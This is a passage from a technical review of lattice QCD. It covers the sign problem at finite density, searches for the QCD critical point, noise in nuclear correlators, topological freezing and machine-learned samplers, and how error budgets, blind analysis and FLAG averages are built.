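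Complex Langevin dynamics needs no probabilities. It evolves the link matrices through a larger space of complex matrices, using a drift term and random noise, and averages along the way. If the process behaves well, the averages are exact however severe the sign problem is. It can also converge to a wrong answer with no visible sign of error, usually because the matrices move too far from their original form. Mandl, Sexty and Unterhuber (2026), in *Finite-density equation of state of hot QCD using the complex Langevin equation*, moved the links back toward that form sixteen times after every update and discarded configurations that were still too far from it. They obtained the first complex Langevin equation of state with physical quark masses and a continuum limit, reaching μ_B/T of 10 and more than 400 times the density of an atomic nucleus. However, their temperatures ranged from 260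 to 600 MeV, far above the roughly 156 MeV at which hadrons dissolve. At lower temperatures the Dirac solves become too slow, and eigenvalues near zero may make the results unreliable.

Shifting the path of integration into the complex plane leaves the integral of a smooth function unchanged but changes the average sign. Contour methods look for a path on which the phase varies less. The phase of exp(−S) is constant on surfaces called Lefschetz thimbles, but the integral may need many thimbles with different phases, and their number may grow exponentially with the volume. The program must also compute the determinant of a matrix with at least one row per site. Contour methods have worked for the four-dimensional Bose gas and for simpler models of fermions. Lawrence and Yamauchi showed that for one two-dimensional gauge theory, no contour removes the sign problem at many values of the coupling.

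Tensor networks replace sampling with direct summation. The program writes Z as a network of small arrays of numbers, then merges neighbouring arrays and drops the least important entries at each step. The cancellations then happen in ordinary arithmetic, but the arrays need a lot of memory. In four dimensions, this method has so far handled the Bose gas and strong-coupling QCD, where the grid is very coarse.

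A quantum computer would evolve the quantum state in real time, with no weights to sample, but this would take many more reliable qubits and operations than are available. Troyer and Wiese doubted that quantum simulators would solve the sign problem in general, because it was unclear whether a quantum computer could solve NP-complete problems. On ordinary computers, complex Langevin and contour methods can follow real-time motion for a few oscillations at most, which is much too short to calculate viscosity.

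Machine learning has improved several of these methods on small models. Neural networks have found good contours in one- and two-dimensional theories. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, has learned to produce extra complex Langevin samples for a toy problem, though it would copy any error in its training data. *Machine learning for lattice QCD* (Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that no machine-learning method that keeps the results exact had become standard in large calculations by late 2025. None had made simulations of dense QCD practical by 30 November 2026, when *Hints for a QCD critical end-point from simulations on a finite lattice* (Borsányi, Fodor and colleagues, 2026) still described the phase diagram as an important open problem. Troyer and Wiese's theorem does not rule out a change of variables that works for QCD, and finding one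 would be a mathematical discovery.

### The search for the critical point

At zero chemical potential, hadrons dissolve into quarks and gluons gradually as the temperature rises, a change called a crossover. Many theorists expect the change to become abrupt at high density, like the boiling of water. The abrupt transition would begin at a critical point, and finding that point has been a main aim of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven.

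Most rows of the table come from Ding's *Lattice QCD at finite temperature and density* (2026), and the last comes from a November 2026 paper by Borsányi and colleagues. Lee–Yang singularities are points at complex values of μ_B where the pressure is not smooth. They reach the real axis at a critical point, so groups track them at high temperatures and extrapolate to lower ones.

| Method | Temperature (MeV) | μ_B (MeV) |
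|---|---|---|
| Lee–Yang, imaginary chemical potential | 105 (+8, −18) | 422 (+80, −35) |
| Lee–Yang, Taylor coefficients | about 100 | about 580 |
| Lee–Yang, 16³×8 grid | 56 (+6, −8) | – |
| Constant-entropy contours | 114 ± 7 | 602 ± 62 |
| Functional methods (equations solved without sampling) | 105–115 | 600–650 |
| Polyakov-loop potential | near 96 | about 960, not converged |

The Lee–Yang estimates come from grids with only six or eight points in the time direction. The third estimate also extrapolates from temperatures above about 120 MeV down to 56 MeV, and the same analysis is consistent with no critical point.

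A separate argument gives an upper limit on the critical point's temperature. If the up and down quarks had no mass, the crossover would become a true phase transition at about 132 MeV, and *QCD Critical Point* (2026) concludes that the critical point, if it exists, must lie below 134 MeV.

Borsányi, Fodor and colleagues (2025) set the main lower limit on the critical point's μ_B in *Lattice QCD constraints on the critical point*. They followed lines of constant entropy from imaginary to real chemical potential. If two lines meet, the entropy has more than one value at that point, which signals an abrupt transition. Some of their 192 analyses produced a critical point, but the combined errors were too large to locate one or prove that it exists. They excluded one below 450 MeV at two standard deviations. The first estimate in the table has its central value in the excluded region, but its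 error bar extends beyond that region.

Lacey (2026), in *Comment on "Lattice QCD constraints on the critical point"*, objects that this limit depends on models. Entropy varies smoothly even near a critical point, so finding no sign of one in the data may mean little, and a finite box smooths out any jump. The limit also relies on an assumed formula for the continuation and on a curve fitted to collision data. The continuation is the weakest part because a smooth formula fitted on one side of zero may miss an abrupt change on the other. Lacey's argument weakens the exclusion but provides no evidence for a critical point below 450 MeV.

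Borsányi and colleagues tried to avoid this weakness in their November 2026 paper. They used the Polyakov loop, which is small when quarks are confined and larger when they are not. Ordinary simulations at zero chemical potential rarely reach the large values that are important in dense matter, so they forced the loop to take each of 36 values in turn, with 70,000 to 100,000 configurations for each. From these they measured an effective potential V, whose minima are at the loop's most probable values. They then expanded V in powers of μ_B/T at a fixed value of the loop. The smooth coefficients can describe a sudden jump because a small change in V can make a different minimum the lowest.

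At 80 MeV the potential had two equally deep minima, a sign of an abrupt transition. It was nearly flat at 96 MeV, as expected near a critical point, and had a single minimum at 120 MeV. This pattern held at all three orders of the expansion, but the chemical potentials fell with each added order. All the runs used a single coarse lattice spacing of 0.2 fm. Borsányi and colleagues say they need finer grids and at least one more order before they can claim a critical point. If the critical point lies near their values, heavy-ion experiments will have trouble reaching it.

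Experiments have not settled the matter either. Collisions create a tiny, short-lived droplet that may never reach equilibrium, so its fluctuations are hard to compare with theory. *Experiment ↔ lattice QCD* (2026) concludes that neither approach alone can currently show whether a critical point exists in the region experiments can reach.

### Noise in nuclei

The number of samples needed can also grow exponentially at zero density, where every weight is positive. A proton correlator, for example, needs 1,700 times as many samples for each extra femtometre. Giorgio Parisi and Peter Lepage explained this growth in the 1980s. The noise in a correlator C depends on the average of |C|². For a proton, C contains three quark propagators, so |C|² describes three quarks and three antiquarks. The lightest state these can form is three pions, which together weigh much less than two protons. The signal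 therefore falls as exp(−m_N t), where m_N is the nucleon mass, while the noise falls only as exp(−3m_π t/2). *Computational Strategies in Lattice QCD* (2010) derives the resulting growth in the number of samples, exp[(2m_N − 3m_π)t]. For a nucleus of A nucleons, the exponent is A times larger, so each extra femtometre takes about 3 million times as many samples for two nucleons and 10¹³ times as many for helium-4. The correlator used to calculate the muon's magnetic moment has a milder form of the same problem.

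*Quantum fluctuations of quarks and gluons in nuclei* (2025) links this to the sign problem. A baryon correlator has a complex phase that varies between configurations, and the average is small because the phases cancel. Here, though, the exponent contains the time separation t instead of the volume, and physicists can choose to work at small t. *Nuclear matrix elements from lattice QCD for electroweak and beyond-Standard-Model processes* (2020) reports that the noise also grows considerably more slowly at intermediate times than the formula predicts.

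Working at small t is risky for nuclei because excited states have not yet died away. In a box 5 fm wide, two nucleons at rest and two moving apart with the smallest allowed momentum differ in energy by only about 65 MeV. The unwanted state's contribution therefore shrinks relative to the wanted one's by a factor of 2.7 each time t increases by 3 fm. Over the first 3 fm, the number of samples required by the formula grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. Contour deformation can reduce such noise without changing the sampling, but Aarts and Sexty list applications only to gauge theories in two and three dimensions.

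### Do two nucleons bind?

In nature, a proton and a neutron bind to form the deuteron, with a binding energy of 2.2 MeV, but two neutrons do not bind. Heavier quarks reduce the noise, so lattice groups first studied nucleon pairs with quarks heavier than those in nature. They disagreed for more than a decade about whether these pairs were bound. Several groups read energies directly from correlators and found that both pairs were bound. The HAL QCD collaboration, which first extracts the force between the nucleons and then solves for their motion, found that neither pair was bound.

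Many of the calculations that found binding created six quarks at one place and removed them as two separate nucleons. With different operators at the two ends, the terms in the correlator can have opposite signs. The contributions of two states can then partly cancel and look like a single state with a lower energy over a range of times. The true energy would emerge at large enough t, but the noise exceeds the signal before then.

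Bulava, Clark and Arjun S. (2025), in *Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass*, tested this at a pion mass of 714 MeV. Using a set of operators for two nucleons with definite momenta, they found no bound state of either pair. Adding the compact six-quark operators did not change the energies, so the first set had not missed a deeply bound state. HAL QCD's method gave qualitatively the same result on the same configurations. Bulava and colleagues concluded that the earlier groups had misidentified the energy levels.

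*Interaction between two hadrons in lattice QCD* (2025) says the consensus is that binding does not occur at heavy quark masses, at least at the lattice spacings tested. It adds that earlier claims of larger bound nuclei are very likely false too, because they relied on the same method, and that later studies based on those nuclei no longer have a sound basis.

Recent work examines how binding changes as the quarks get lighter. *Two-nucleon systems at mπ≈292 MeV from lattice QCD* (2026) finds that, at a pion mass of 292 MeV, the nucleons in both pairs attract each other but do not bind. *Quark-Mass Dependence of Light-Nuclei Masses from Lattice QCD* (2026) reaches the physical pion mass, where its results are consistent with a weakly bound deuteron and the two-neutron system moves towards being unbound. Its lowest energies lie within about 10 MeV of the threshold for binding, a range several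 times wider than the deuteron's 2.2 MeV binding energy.

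## Slow sampling on fine grids and machine-learned remedies

Even when every weight is positive, a lattice group can struggle to collect enough independent configurations. Successive hybrid Monte Carlo configurations resemble each other, and the resemblance lasts longer on finer grids, which is called critical slowing down.

The autocorrelation time τ measures how long the resemblance lasts. For a quantity with standard deviation σ, a run of N updates gives a statistical error of

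σ √(2τ/N)

so the run is worth only N/(2τ) independent configurations. As the lattice spacing a shrinks, τ usually grows as a^(−z), where the exponent z depends on both the algorithm and the quantity.

Boyle explains the mechanism with a weakly coupled gluon field, whose waves behave like independent oscillators during a trajectory. Short waves oscillate quickly, so the program must take small steps, while long waves hardly change in the same time. A finer grid adds shorter waves, so no single trajectory length suits them all. In this simple case z is 1, but one feature of the real gluon field changes far more slowly.

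### Stuck in one topological sector

Some gluon fields contain twists that no gradual change can undo, like a twist in a buckled belt. The topological charge Q counts these twists, with those in the opposite direction counted as negative. In continuous space-time with periodic boundaries, Q is a whole number, and fields with different values of Q form separate sectors.

On a grid the separation is incomplete. A twist can shrink to about the size of the lattice spacing and vanish, which changes Q by one. But the fields halfway through this change have a large action, and their share of the total weight falls as a high power of the spacing (Lüscher and Schaefer, 2011, *Lattice QCD without topology barriers*). Hybrid Monte Carlo moves through the space of fields continuously, so it can change Q only by passing through these improbable fields, which it seldom does. On a fine enough grid Q can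 keep one value for an entire run, which physicists call topological freezing.

Some calculations need the spread of Q itself. Cosmologists want it at temperatures up to about 1 GeV because it helps to fix the mass of the axion, a hypothetical particle that could make up dark matter. Bonanno, Clemente and colleagues (2024) point out in *Full QCD with milder topological freezing* that reaching 1 GeV takes lattice spacings of about 0.01 fm, and that freezing makes temperatures above 500 to 600 MeV very hard to reach.

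### A fifth power or an exponential

Schaefer, Sommer and Virotta (2010), in *Critical slowing down and error analysis in lattice QCD simulations*, measured the effect in simulations without quarks, using a box 2.2 fm wide. The table gives autocorrelation times in units of the algorithm's fictitious time, adjusted for the fraction of links that each trajectory changes. The average of Q is zero by symmetry, so they tracked Q². The smeared plaquette is the average over the grid's smallest squares after smoothing.

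| Spacing (fm) | τ for Q² | τ for smeared plaquette |
|---|---|---|
| 0.140 | 5.9 ± 0.5 | 30 ± 5 |
| 0.093 | 48 ± 11 | 57 ± 13 |
| 0.070 | 178 ± 54 | 42 ± 7 |
| 0.047 | 2,453 ± 959 | 55 ± 5 |

As the spacing fell to a third of its initial value, the autocorrelation time of Q² rose about 400-fold, while that of the plaquette less than doubled. The run on the finest grid lasted more than 700,000 units but contained only about 75 independent values of Q².

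A power law fitted to the three finest grids gives z of about 5. Halving the spacing in a fixed box takes about 32 times the work before accounting for slower sampling, which adds another factor of about 32, for a total of about 1,000.

An exponential, τ ∝ exp(0.4 fm/a), fits the same data equally well. Reducing the grid spacing from 0.047 to 0.02 fm would multiply τ by about 70 under the power law and by nearly 100,000 under the exponential. Physicists have not settled which form is right. Bonanno and colleagues describe the growth as compatible with an exponential, while *Parallel Tempered Metadynamics for full QCD* (Eichhorn, Fuwa and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly the fifth power of 1/a "or even faster".

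The absolute size of τ also depends on the formulation. At 0.09 fm, Schaefer and colleagues found that switching from Wilson's gluon action to another common one raised τ for Q² from 34 to 220. Adding two dynamical quarks at about 0.07 fm reduced τ roughly tenfold, and they could not explain why.

Freezing also affects calculations of hadron masses. On a grid with a spacing of 0.068 fm, τ was about 200 for Q² but below 20 for the masses and decay constants of the mesons tested. The slow motion still leaves a long, faint tail in the autocorrelations of these meson quantities. For a meson made of charm quarks, the tail contributed about half of τ, and the usual analysis, which cuts it off, sometimes understated the error by a factor of two. Schaefer and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the tail. They also warn that a run cannot be used to detect motion that takes longer than the run.

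Eichhorn and colleagues give an example of that danger. They ran standard hybrid Monte Carlo with two flavours of quark at a spacing of 0.037 fm, using a gluon action that freezes easily. Q stayed at zero for all 9,900 trajectories. The smeared plaquette was almost ten standard errors away from its value in a second simulation that moved between sectors. The difference was only about 0.001 per cent, but the frozen run's estimated error was far too small.

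### Opening the ends of the grid

A standard grid is periodic in time, so its last time slice connects back to the first. Lüscher and Schaefer removed the barriers by leaving the two ends open, which lets a twist slide out through an end. Q then changes smoothly and no longer has to be a whole number. Hadron masses stay the same, and the effect of the ends shrinks exponentially towards the middle.

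In their tests without quarks, τ grew roughly as a⁻² instead of a⁻⁵, so halving the spacing takes about 128 times the work instead of 1,000. *Lattice QCD with 2+1 Flavors and Open Boundaries* (Söldner, 2015) reports that the CLS collaboration, a group of mainly European institutes, adopted open boundaries for its large ensembles because of the long autocorrelations at spacings below about 0.05 fm.

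Groups that use open ends must discard the regions near them, so they need longer grids and can average over fewer positions. The twists enter at the ends and have to diffuse inwards, and *Scaling flow-based approaches for topology sampling in SU(3) gauge theory* (2025) identifies this diffusion as the remaining limit on speed. Boyle also objects that a frozen Q is a useful warning that a simulation is not sampling properly, and that open boundaries remove the warning without necessarily curing every other slow motion.

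### Tempering

Parallel tempering keeps the periodic grid but gains the faster sampling of a grid with open boundaries. Bonanno and colleagues adapted a version that Martin Hasenbusch had devised for a two-dimensional model.

1. The program simulates several copies of the grid at once. They differ only in a small cube on one boundary, called the defect. In the first copy the links that cross it have their normal strength, and in the last they have none, which opens a hole. The copies in between have intermediate strengths.
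2. Each copy evolves separately by hybrid Monte Carlo. Q changes easily in the copy with the hole.
3. The program regularly proposes to swap the configurations of neighbouring copies and accepts with probability min(1, exp(−ΔS)), where ΔS is the resulting change in the total action.
4. It measures physical quantities only in the first copy, which is fully periodic and has no defect. It also shifts this copy by one site in a random direction, so that the defect acts on a different place next time.

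Swaps take little work because ΔS involves only links near the defect. The group left the quark determinant out of the modification, so it cancels. With up, down and strange quarks at the physical point, they avoided freezing at grid spacings down to about 0.02 fm. However, every copy needs its own trajectories and Dirac solves.

Eichhorn and colleagues use only two copies, and add to the second a potential that depends on Q and flattens the barriers between sectors. The test for swapping the copies involves only this potential. On the 0.037 fm grid, where standard hybrid Monte Carlo had been stuck, the method moved repeatedly between sectors. At 0.063 fm, where both methods worked, it took 2.3 times as much computing but made the errors on the spread of Q 2.6 times smaller, a net gain of about a factor of three. These are early tests on 24⁴ grids, and the finer grid spans only about 0.9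 fm. The group does not yet know whether τ also grows more slowly as the spacing shrinks.

Longer trajectories also help, but only by a constant factor. In *Enhanced Sampling Techniques for Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026), Eichhorn, Fuwa and colleagues found no sign that longer trajectories reduce the exponent.

### Fourier acceleration and field transformations

Tempering deals with the barriers between sectors. The general slowdown within a sector comes from a mismatch between short and long waves, which physicists have tried to correct directly.

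Fourier acceleration changes the random momenta so that long waves move faster relative to short ones. Boyle reported in 2023 that a modern version made long-distance quantities decorrelate faster per evaluation of the quark force. But this version needs a more complicated integration step, and nobody had yet shown that it reduces running time.

A field transformation changes the variables and leaves the momenta alone. The program evolves a field V, computes the physical field U(V) from it, and corrects the weight by the Jacobian of the transformation, the factor by which it stretches or squeezes the space of fields. A suitable transformation slows the short waves. An American project ran this method with dynamical quarks on a 16³×48 grid. The transformation added about 35 per cent to the running time, and it was not yet known whether it would save more than that.

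### Normalizing flows

In the extreme case, the change of variables would turn pure noise into correctly distributed gluon fields. Every configuration would then be independent of the last, and critical slowing down would disappear. Lüscher showed in principle how to build such a map as a series, but the series converges too poorly to be practical on fine grids. Kanwar and colleagues describe normalizing flows, which replace the series with a neural network.

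1. The program draws a random field V from a simple distribution whose density q₀(V) is known exactly, such as an independent random matrix on every link.
2. It passes V through a stack of layers. Each layer keeps some links fixed, feeds them into a neural network, and changes the other links according to the output. Because the fixed links survive unchanged, one can always repeat the calculation and undo the layer, however complicated the network is.
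3. Each layer has a Jacobian that is easy to compute. Their product, det J, gives the exact density of the finished field U, q(U) = q₀(V)/|det J|.
4. The program compares this density with the desired one through the weight w(U) = exp(−S(U))/q(U). After a configuration U, it accepts a new one U′ with probability min(1, w(U′)/w(U)). If it rejects U′, it counts U again.

As in hybrid Monte Carlo, the accept-or-reject test keeps the averages exact in the long run, so a bad network wastes samples but does not bias the result. Training minimizes the average of log q(U) + S(U) over the network's own output, so training can start without any existing configurations.

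Flows are hard to scale to large volumes. The efficiency of a flow is ⟨w⟩²/⟨w²⟩, roughly the fraction of its output that counts as independent samples. Errors in different parts of the grid are nearly independent, so their efficiencies multiply. If a network reaches 90 per cent on a small grid, the same local accuracy on a grid twice as wide in all four dimensions gives an efficiency of 0.9¹⁶, or 19 per cent. Doubling the width again gives 0.9²⁵⁶, about 2×10⁻¹². To keep the efficiency constant, the network would have to become more accurate at every site as the grid grows.

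Hybrid Monte Carlo avoids this problem because it starts from a configuration that is already probable and can restore its acceptance rate by taking slightly smaller steps. Boyle therefore doubts that flows that start from noise will scale, and suggests using flows to update limited regions of the grid instead. Dynamical quarks make this harder because the quark determinant depends on the whole grid.

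Training takes a large fixed amount of computing before the first useful sample. As an illustration, if training took as much computing as generating 5,000 independent configurations with hybrid Monte Carlo, and each flow sample took half as much as one such configuration, the flow would break even at 10,000 configurations, ten times the size of a typical ensemble. Kanwar and colleagues describe the same trade-off but give no general figure for the amount of training computation or the break-even point. A network trained for several couplings or quark masses at once could spread the initial computing over more ensembles.

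### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to existing configurations in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to estimate the direction back towards more probable fields. Following these directions from fresh noise produces new configurations. These follow the target distribution only approximately, so exact results require an accept-or-reject test or reweighting.

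Unlike a flow trained on its own output, a diffusion model needs correctly distributed training examples, which in practice come from hybrid Monte Carlo. This is a problem when sampling is slow, because a frozen run would supply examples from only one topological sector, leaving the network with no data about the others.

### What has reached realistic grids

Production grids have 10⁷ to 10⁹ sites. Aarts and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that work on learned samplers still focused mainly on models with fewer than four dimensions, despite some attempts in four. Progress has been slow partly because machine-learning researchers mostly use general Python libraries, while lattice programs rely on code written for supercomputers. Networks for gluon fields also seem to need the theory's symmetries built in, so standard designs are hard to reuse.

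Flows are closer to practical use for reducing noise. To measure how a hadron mass changes with a quark mass, researchers can generate two ensembles with slightly different quark masses and subtract the results, but the statistical errors can easily exceed such a small difference. A flow can instead turn each configuration of the first ensemble into a matching one for the second, so that most of the fluctuations cancel. If the paired values have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the difference falls 100-fold, and so does the number of configurations needed. The two distributions are almost the same, so the flow makes only small changes and stays efficient. Kanwar and colleagues judge current flows viable for this purpose at typical lattice QCD sizes.

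Other learned methods have brought smaller gains. One trains a network to approximate a quantity that is slow to compute, then corrects the bias with exact calculations on a subset of configurations. In the few full-scale trials, this saved about 20 per cent of the computing, which Kanwar and colleagues consider too little to justify the human effort. Another method subtracts from the measured quantity a learned function that is known to average zero but fluctuates with that quantity. With only 1,000 to 10,000 configurations to train on, the network tends to fit their noise.

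### How this barrier differs from the sign problem

Topological freezing and the sign problem both multiply the number of configurations a group needs, but freezing comes from the sampling algorithm. Hybrid Monte Carlo makes gradual changes to one periodic grid, and a different set of updates can reach the other topological sectors without changing the integral. Bonanno and colleagues note that no general exact cure exists, but several methods reduce the growth of the autocorrelation time τ to a small power of the inverse lattice spacing.

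The cancellations in dense matter are a property of the integral, so the number of configurations needed would grow exponentially with the volume even if a sampler made each one fully independent. Contour deformation can reduce the cancellations in some models, but Kanwar and colleagues judge that cold, dense QCD on realistic grids is many orders of magnitude out of reach. They expect learned methods for noisy correlators to achieve more in the near term.

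## How results are checked: error budgets, blind analysis and FLAG averages

A frozen simulation can produce an error estimate that is far too small, with no visible sign of a problem. Many other mistakes are just as hard to notice, because a lattice program returns a number even if the grid is too coarse or the box too small. The analyst then makes dozens of choices, such as which grids to leave out and where to start a fit. Someone who knows the expected answer can adjust these choices until the result looks right, without intending to deceive.

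These choices can matter more than the data. Two groups analysed the same lattice data on the energy of a heavy quark and antiquark, but treated the series in powers of the coupling differently. *FLAG Review 2024* (Aoki, Blum and colleagues, 2024) reports that their values for Λ, the energy that fixes the strength of the strong coupling, differ by 24 MeV, or about 7 per cent.

### An error budget

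An error budget lists every known source of error and estimates its size. The hadronic vacuum polarization (HVP), the effect of short-lived quarks and gluons on a photon, is the largest source of uncertainty in the predicted magnetism of the muon. BMW has published three successive error budgets for it. In *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) divide the error into five parts and explain how the group reduced each one between 2017 and 2024.

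| Source of error | Main improvements |
|---|---|
| Statistics | Better algorithms, which allowed more samples; exact treatment of the low modes |
| Finite box | Extra simulations in an 11 fm box, alongside the usual 6 fm |
| Continuum extrapolation | A seventh lattice spacing, 0.048 fm; separate extrapolations for short, medium and long times |
| Inputs that fix the spacing and quark masses | The mass of the Omega baryon as a new input |
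| Electromagnetism and the up-down mass difference | Calculation of all the contributions |

An error budget helps a group decide how to use its computing time. In 2017 the largest error came from the 6 fm box, so more configurations in the same box would have reduced the total error very little. The 11 fm box removed most of that error, and the group could then work on the other four. The total error fell by a factor of 3.4 in 2020 and by a further factor of 1.6 in 2024.

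Independent errors add in quadrature, so the largest one dominates the total. In October 2026 the European group ETMC published its own HVP calculation, *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues, 2026). In units of 10⁻¹⁰, the statistical error is 5.5 and the systematic error is 4.2, for a total of √(5.5² + 4.2²) = 6.9, about 1 per cent of the result. Halving the systematic error would only reduce the total to 5.9.

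The same calculation shows why scale setting needs a separate entry in the error budget. ETMC simulated a simplified theory with equal up and down quark masses and no electromagnetism. This theory does not exist in nature, so physicists have to agree on its inputs. ETMC used the pion's decay constant to fix the lattice spacing, then repeated the analysis with a length derived from smoothing the gluon field. The two results differ by 0.7 per cent, although they come from the same simulations. To compare its result with nature, the group added a correction for the effects it had left out, taken from *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), a joint review by specialists. The uncertainty in that correction raised the total error from 7.4 to 8.1.

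### Turning many fits into one error

The continuum extrapolation offers the most freedom. BMW fits its data with curves of the form

A₀ + A₂ a² α_s^γ + A₄ a⁴ + A₆ a⁶

where α_s is the strong coupling at lattice spacing a and A₀ is the value in the continuum limit. The group tries six values of γ between 0 and 2.5. For each, it fits the full curve, then the curve without the last term, then without the last two, which makes eighteen forms. It also repeats fits without some of the coarsest grids and varies the physical inputs. Each fit then gets a weight,

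w = exp[−½(χ² + 2n_par − n_data)]

Here χ² is the sum of the squared distances between curve and data, in units of the data's errors, n_par is the number of adjustable parameters and n_data is the number of data points. The formula is a version of the Akaike information criterion, which penalises needlessly flexible curves. Adding a parameter raises the weight only if it lowers χ² by more than 2, and dropping a data point only if it lowers χ² by more than 1.

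Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has seven data points and tries two fits.

| | Straight line in a² | Line plus an a⁴ term |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 3 |
| χ² | 9 | 5 |
| Weight | e⁻³ = 0.050 | e⁻² = 0.135 |
| Share of total weight | 27% | 73% |
| Continuum value | 100.0 ± 0.5 | 102.0 ± 1.0 |

BMW's procedure adds the two bell curves in these proportions and takes the median, 101.5, as the result. The middle 68 per cent of the combined distribution runs from 100.0 to 102.8, and half that width is 1.4. The group also calculates a quarter of the width of the 95 per cent band, here 1.1, and uses the larger value as the error. This gives 101.5 ± 1.4. The error is larger than that of either fit because the fits disagree.

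However, an average covers only the fit forms that someone tried. The weights always add up to 100 per cent across those fits, so if an untried third curve would have given 104, the quoted error would not reflect it. Adding several near-copies of one curve also increases that curve's influence. The weights measure only how well each curve describes the data at the simulated spacings, but the result is needed at zero spacing. Theory limits which terms can appear, but the best test is a finer grid, which takes far more computing.

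### Blind analysis

Weighting the fits still leaves the analyst free to choose which ones to include, so some groups hide the answer from themselves. Before analysing the 2024 data, BMW and its partner collaboration DMZ multiplied all the hadronic vacuum polarization (HVP) data by unknown random numbers. They removed these factors only when the analysis was final and the paper almost complete.

If the hidden factor were 1.04, for example, every value and every error would grow by 4 per cent, but each χ² and each weight would stay the same. The analysts could still judge the quality of a fit, but not whether the result was close to anyone's prediction. The HVP is proportional to the correlator used to calculate it, so dividing the final number by 1.04 would recover the unblinded value. Once BMW and DMZ removed the real factors, their result agreed with those of two other lattice groups.

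An analyst could work out a single blinding factor by comparing part of the blinded HVP with published values. Many groups have published the part that comes from times between 0.4 and 1.0 fm, and Stokes and colleagues describe the agreement between these results as excellent. Alexandrou and colleagues instead blinded their most important input, the light-quark correlator, with a shift that varied with time, so a comparison over one range of times would reveal little about the shift elsewhere.

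Blinding prevents a group from steering its result towards a known value, but it does not reveal a programming mistake, a missing fit form or a source of error that nobody considered. Finding these problems requires comparison with other groups' results.

### How FLAG rates and averages results

The Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), founded in 2007, reviews and compares lattice results about every three years and tries to give outsiders the best current lattice value for each quantity. The 2024 review is its sixth, and Alexandrou and colleagues still called it the latest in October 2026. Members of each working group must come from different collaborations and generally do not rate their own papers.

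FLAG gives each calculation a green star, a green circle or a red square for each main source of systematic error. The table gives the usual requirements, slightly simplified.

| Source of error | Green star | Green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Quark mass | At least three pion masses, the lightest below 200 MeV | At least three pion masses, the lightest between 200 and 400 MeV |
| Continuum | At least three spacings, two of them below 0.1 fm, with a² varying at least 2-fold | At least two spacings, one below 0.1 fm, with a² varying at least 1.4-fold |
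| Volume | (m_π/200 MeV)² exp(4 − m_πL) below 1, or at least three volumes | Same with 3 in place of 4, or at least two volumes |

For a pion of 135 MeV, FLAG's star rating for volume requires a box about 4.7 fm wide, and its circle rating requires 3.2 fm. FLAG excludes any result with a red square from its averages. It also requires a complete error budget and, except for simple updates of published work, publication in a peer-reviewed journal. It leaves out quenched results and averages results with three flavours of dynamical quark separately from those with four.

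The ratings apply to the simulation, not to the quality of the analysis, so a group can earn stars in every category and still underestimate its error. Aoki and colleagues call the criteria "subjective and evolving".

To average the results that pass, FLAG adds each one's statistical and systematic errors in quadrature to get a total error σᵢ, and gives it the weight

ωᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σⱼ²)

If the results scatter more than their errors allow, so that χ² per degree of freedom exceeds 1, FLAG stretches the errors by the square root of that ratio. (The number of degrees of freedom is the number of results minus one.)

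Results are often correlated because several groups may analyse the same configurations. When FLAG suspects that two results share a source of error, it treats the errors from that source as fully correlated, so averaging does not reduce them. For example, averaging two results that each have an error of 1 gives an error of about 0.7 if they are independent, but 1 if their errors are fully correlated.

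### A worked average: the light quark mass

Three calculations with four flavours contribute to FLAG's average for the mean mass of the up and down quarks. Two come from the European Twisted Mass collaboration (ETM), and the third, from Fermilab, MILC and TUMQCD, used staggered quarks. Each result's weight in the average and its distance from the average can be calculated from the published values.

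| Calculation | Mass (MeV) | Weight | Distance from average, in its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETM, 2014 | 3.70 ± 0.17 | 2% | 1.6 above |
| Fermilab/MILC/TUMQCD, 2018 | 3.404 ± 0.025 | 91% | 0.9 below |
| ETM, 2021 | 3.636 ± 0.089 | 7% | 2.3 above |

The weighted mean is 3.427 MeV, with an error of 0.024 before stretching. But χ² per degree of freedom is 4.5, so FLAG multiplies the error by √4.5, or 2.1, and quotes 3.427 ± 0.051. The average is therefore only half as precise as its most precise ingredient. (A later table in the same chapter prints 3.410 ± 0.043, which does not match this calculation.)

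Stretching the error records the disagreement but does not explain it. Aoki and colleagues found a clue in the continuum extrapolations, which they measure with

δ = |Q(a_min) − Q(0)| / σ_Q

The quantity δ is the distance between the value on the finest grid and the extrapolated one, in units of the final error. In its 2021 calculation, ETM obtained the quark mass in two ways. The values from baryon masses agree well with the average, while those from meson masses are higher and rely on much longer extrapolations, with δ between 4 and 4.5. FLAG's rules allow a working group to increase the error when δ exceeds 3, in this case by a factor of 1.7 to 2. The working group decided against it because ETM's systematic error was already fairly large.

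Decays of B mesons, which contain a bottom quark, pose the same problem. FLAG increased the errors there too, but *The Semileptonic B Frontier* (2026) calls the situation "at least uncomfortable". *Status and outlook of quark flavour physics* (2025) also notes that lattice groups still have to resolve tensions among familiar quantities.

### When the quoted error was too small

The strange quark's mass shows how an incomplete error budget can mislead. A lattice calculation gives the mass in a form that depends on its grid, and a conversion factor turns it into the standard definition. In 2004 MILC and its partners estimated this factor from the first term of a series and obtained 76 ± 8 MeV. Including the second term raised the result to 87 ± 6 MeV without new simulations. FLAG's three-flavour average is now 92.4 ± 1.0 MeV.

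In 2008 the PACS-CS collaboration published a strange quark mass of 72.7 ± 0.8 MeV, which is below today's average by 25 times the quoted error. A year later it obtained 92.8 ± 1.1 MeV, using a simulation to compute the factor that converts the lattice mass to the standard MS-bar scheme. FLAG's criteria exclude the 2008 result.

For the nucleon's axial charge, g_A, which helps to determine how fast neutrons decay, the neglected error came from excited states. To calculate g_A, a program creates a nucleon, lets the weak force act on it after a time t, and removes it at time τ. The ratio of correlators is

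R(t, τ) = g_A + c₁ exp(−Δt) + c₂ exp(−Δ(τ − t)) + …

where Δ is the energy gap to the next state. Noise limits τ to about 1.5 fm. A nucleon accompanied by two pions at rest lies only about 270 MeV above the nucleon alone, so even halfway between creation and removal, the exponential factor for this state is still about a third.

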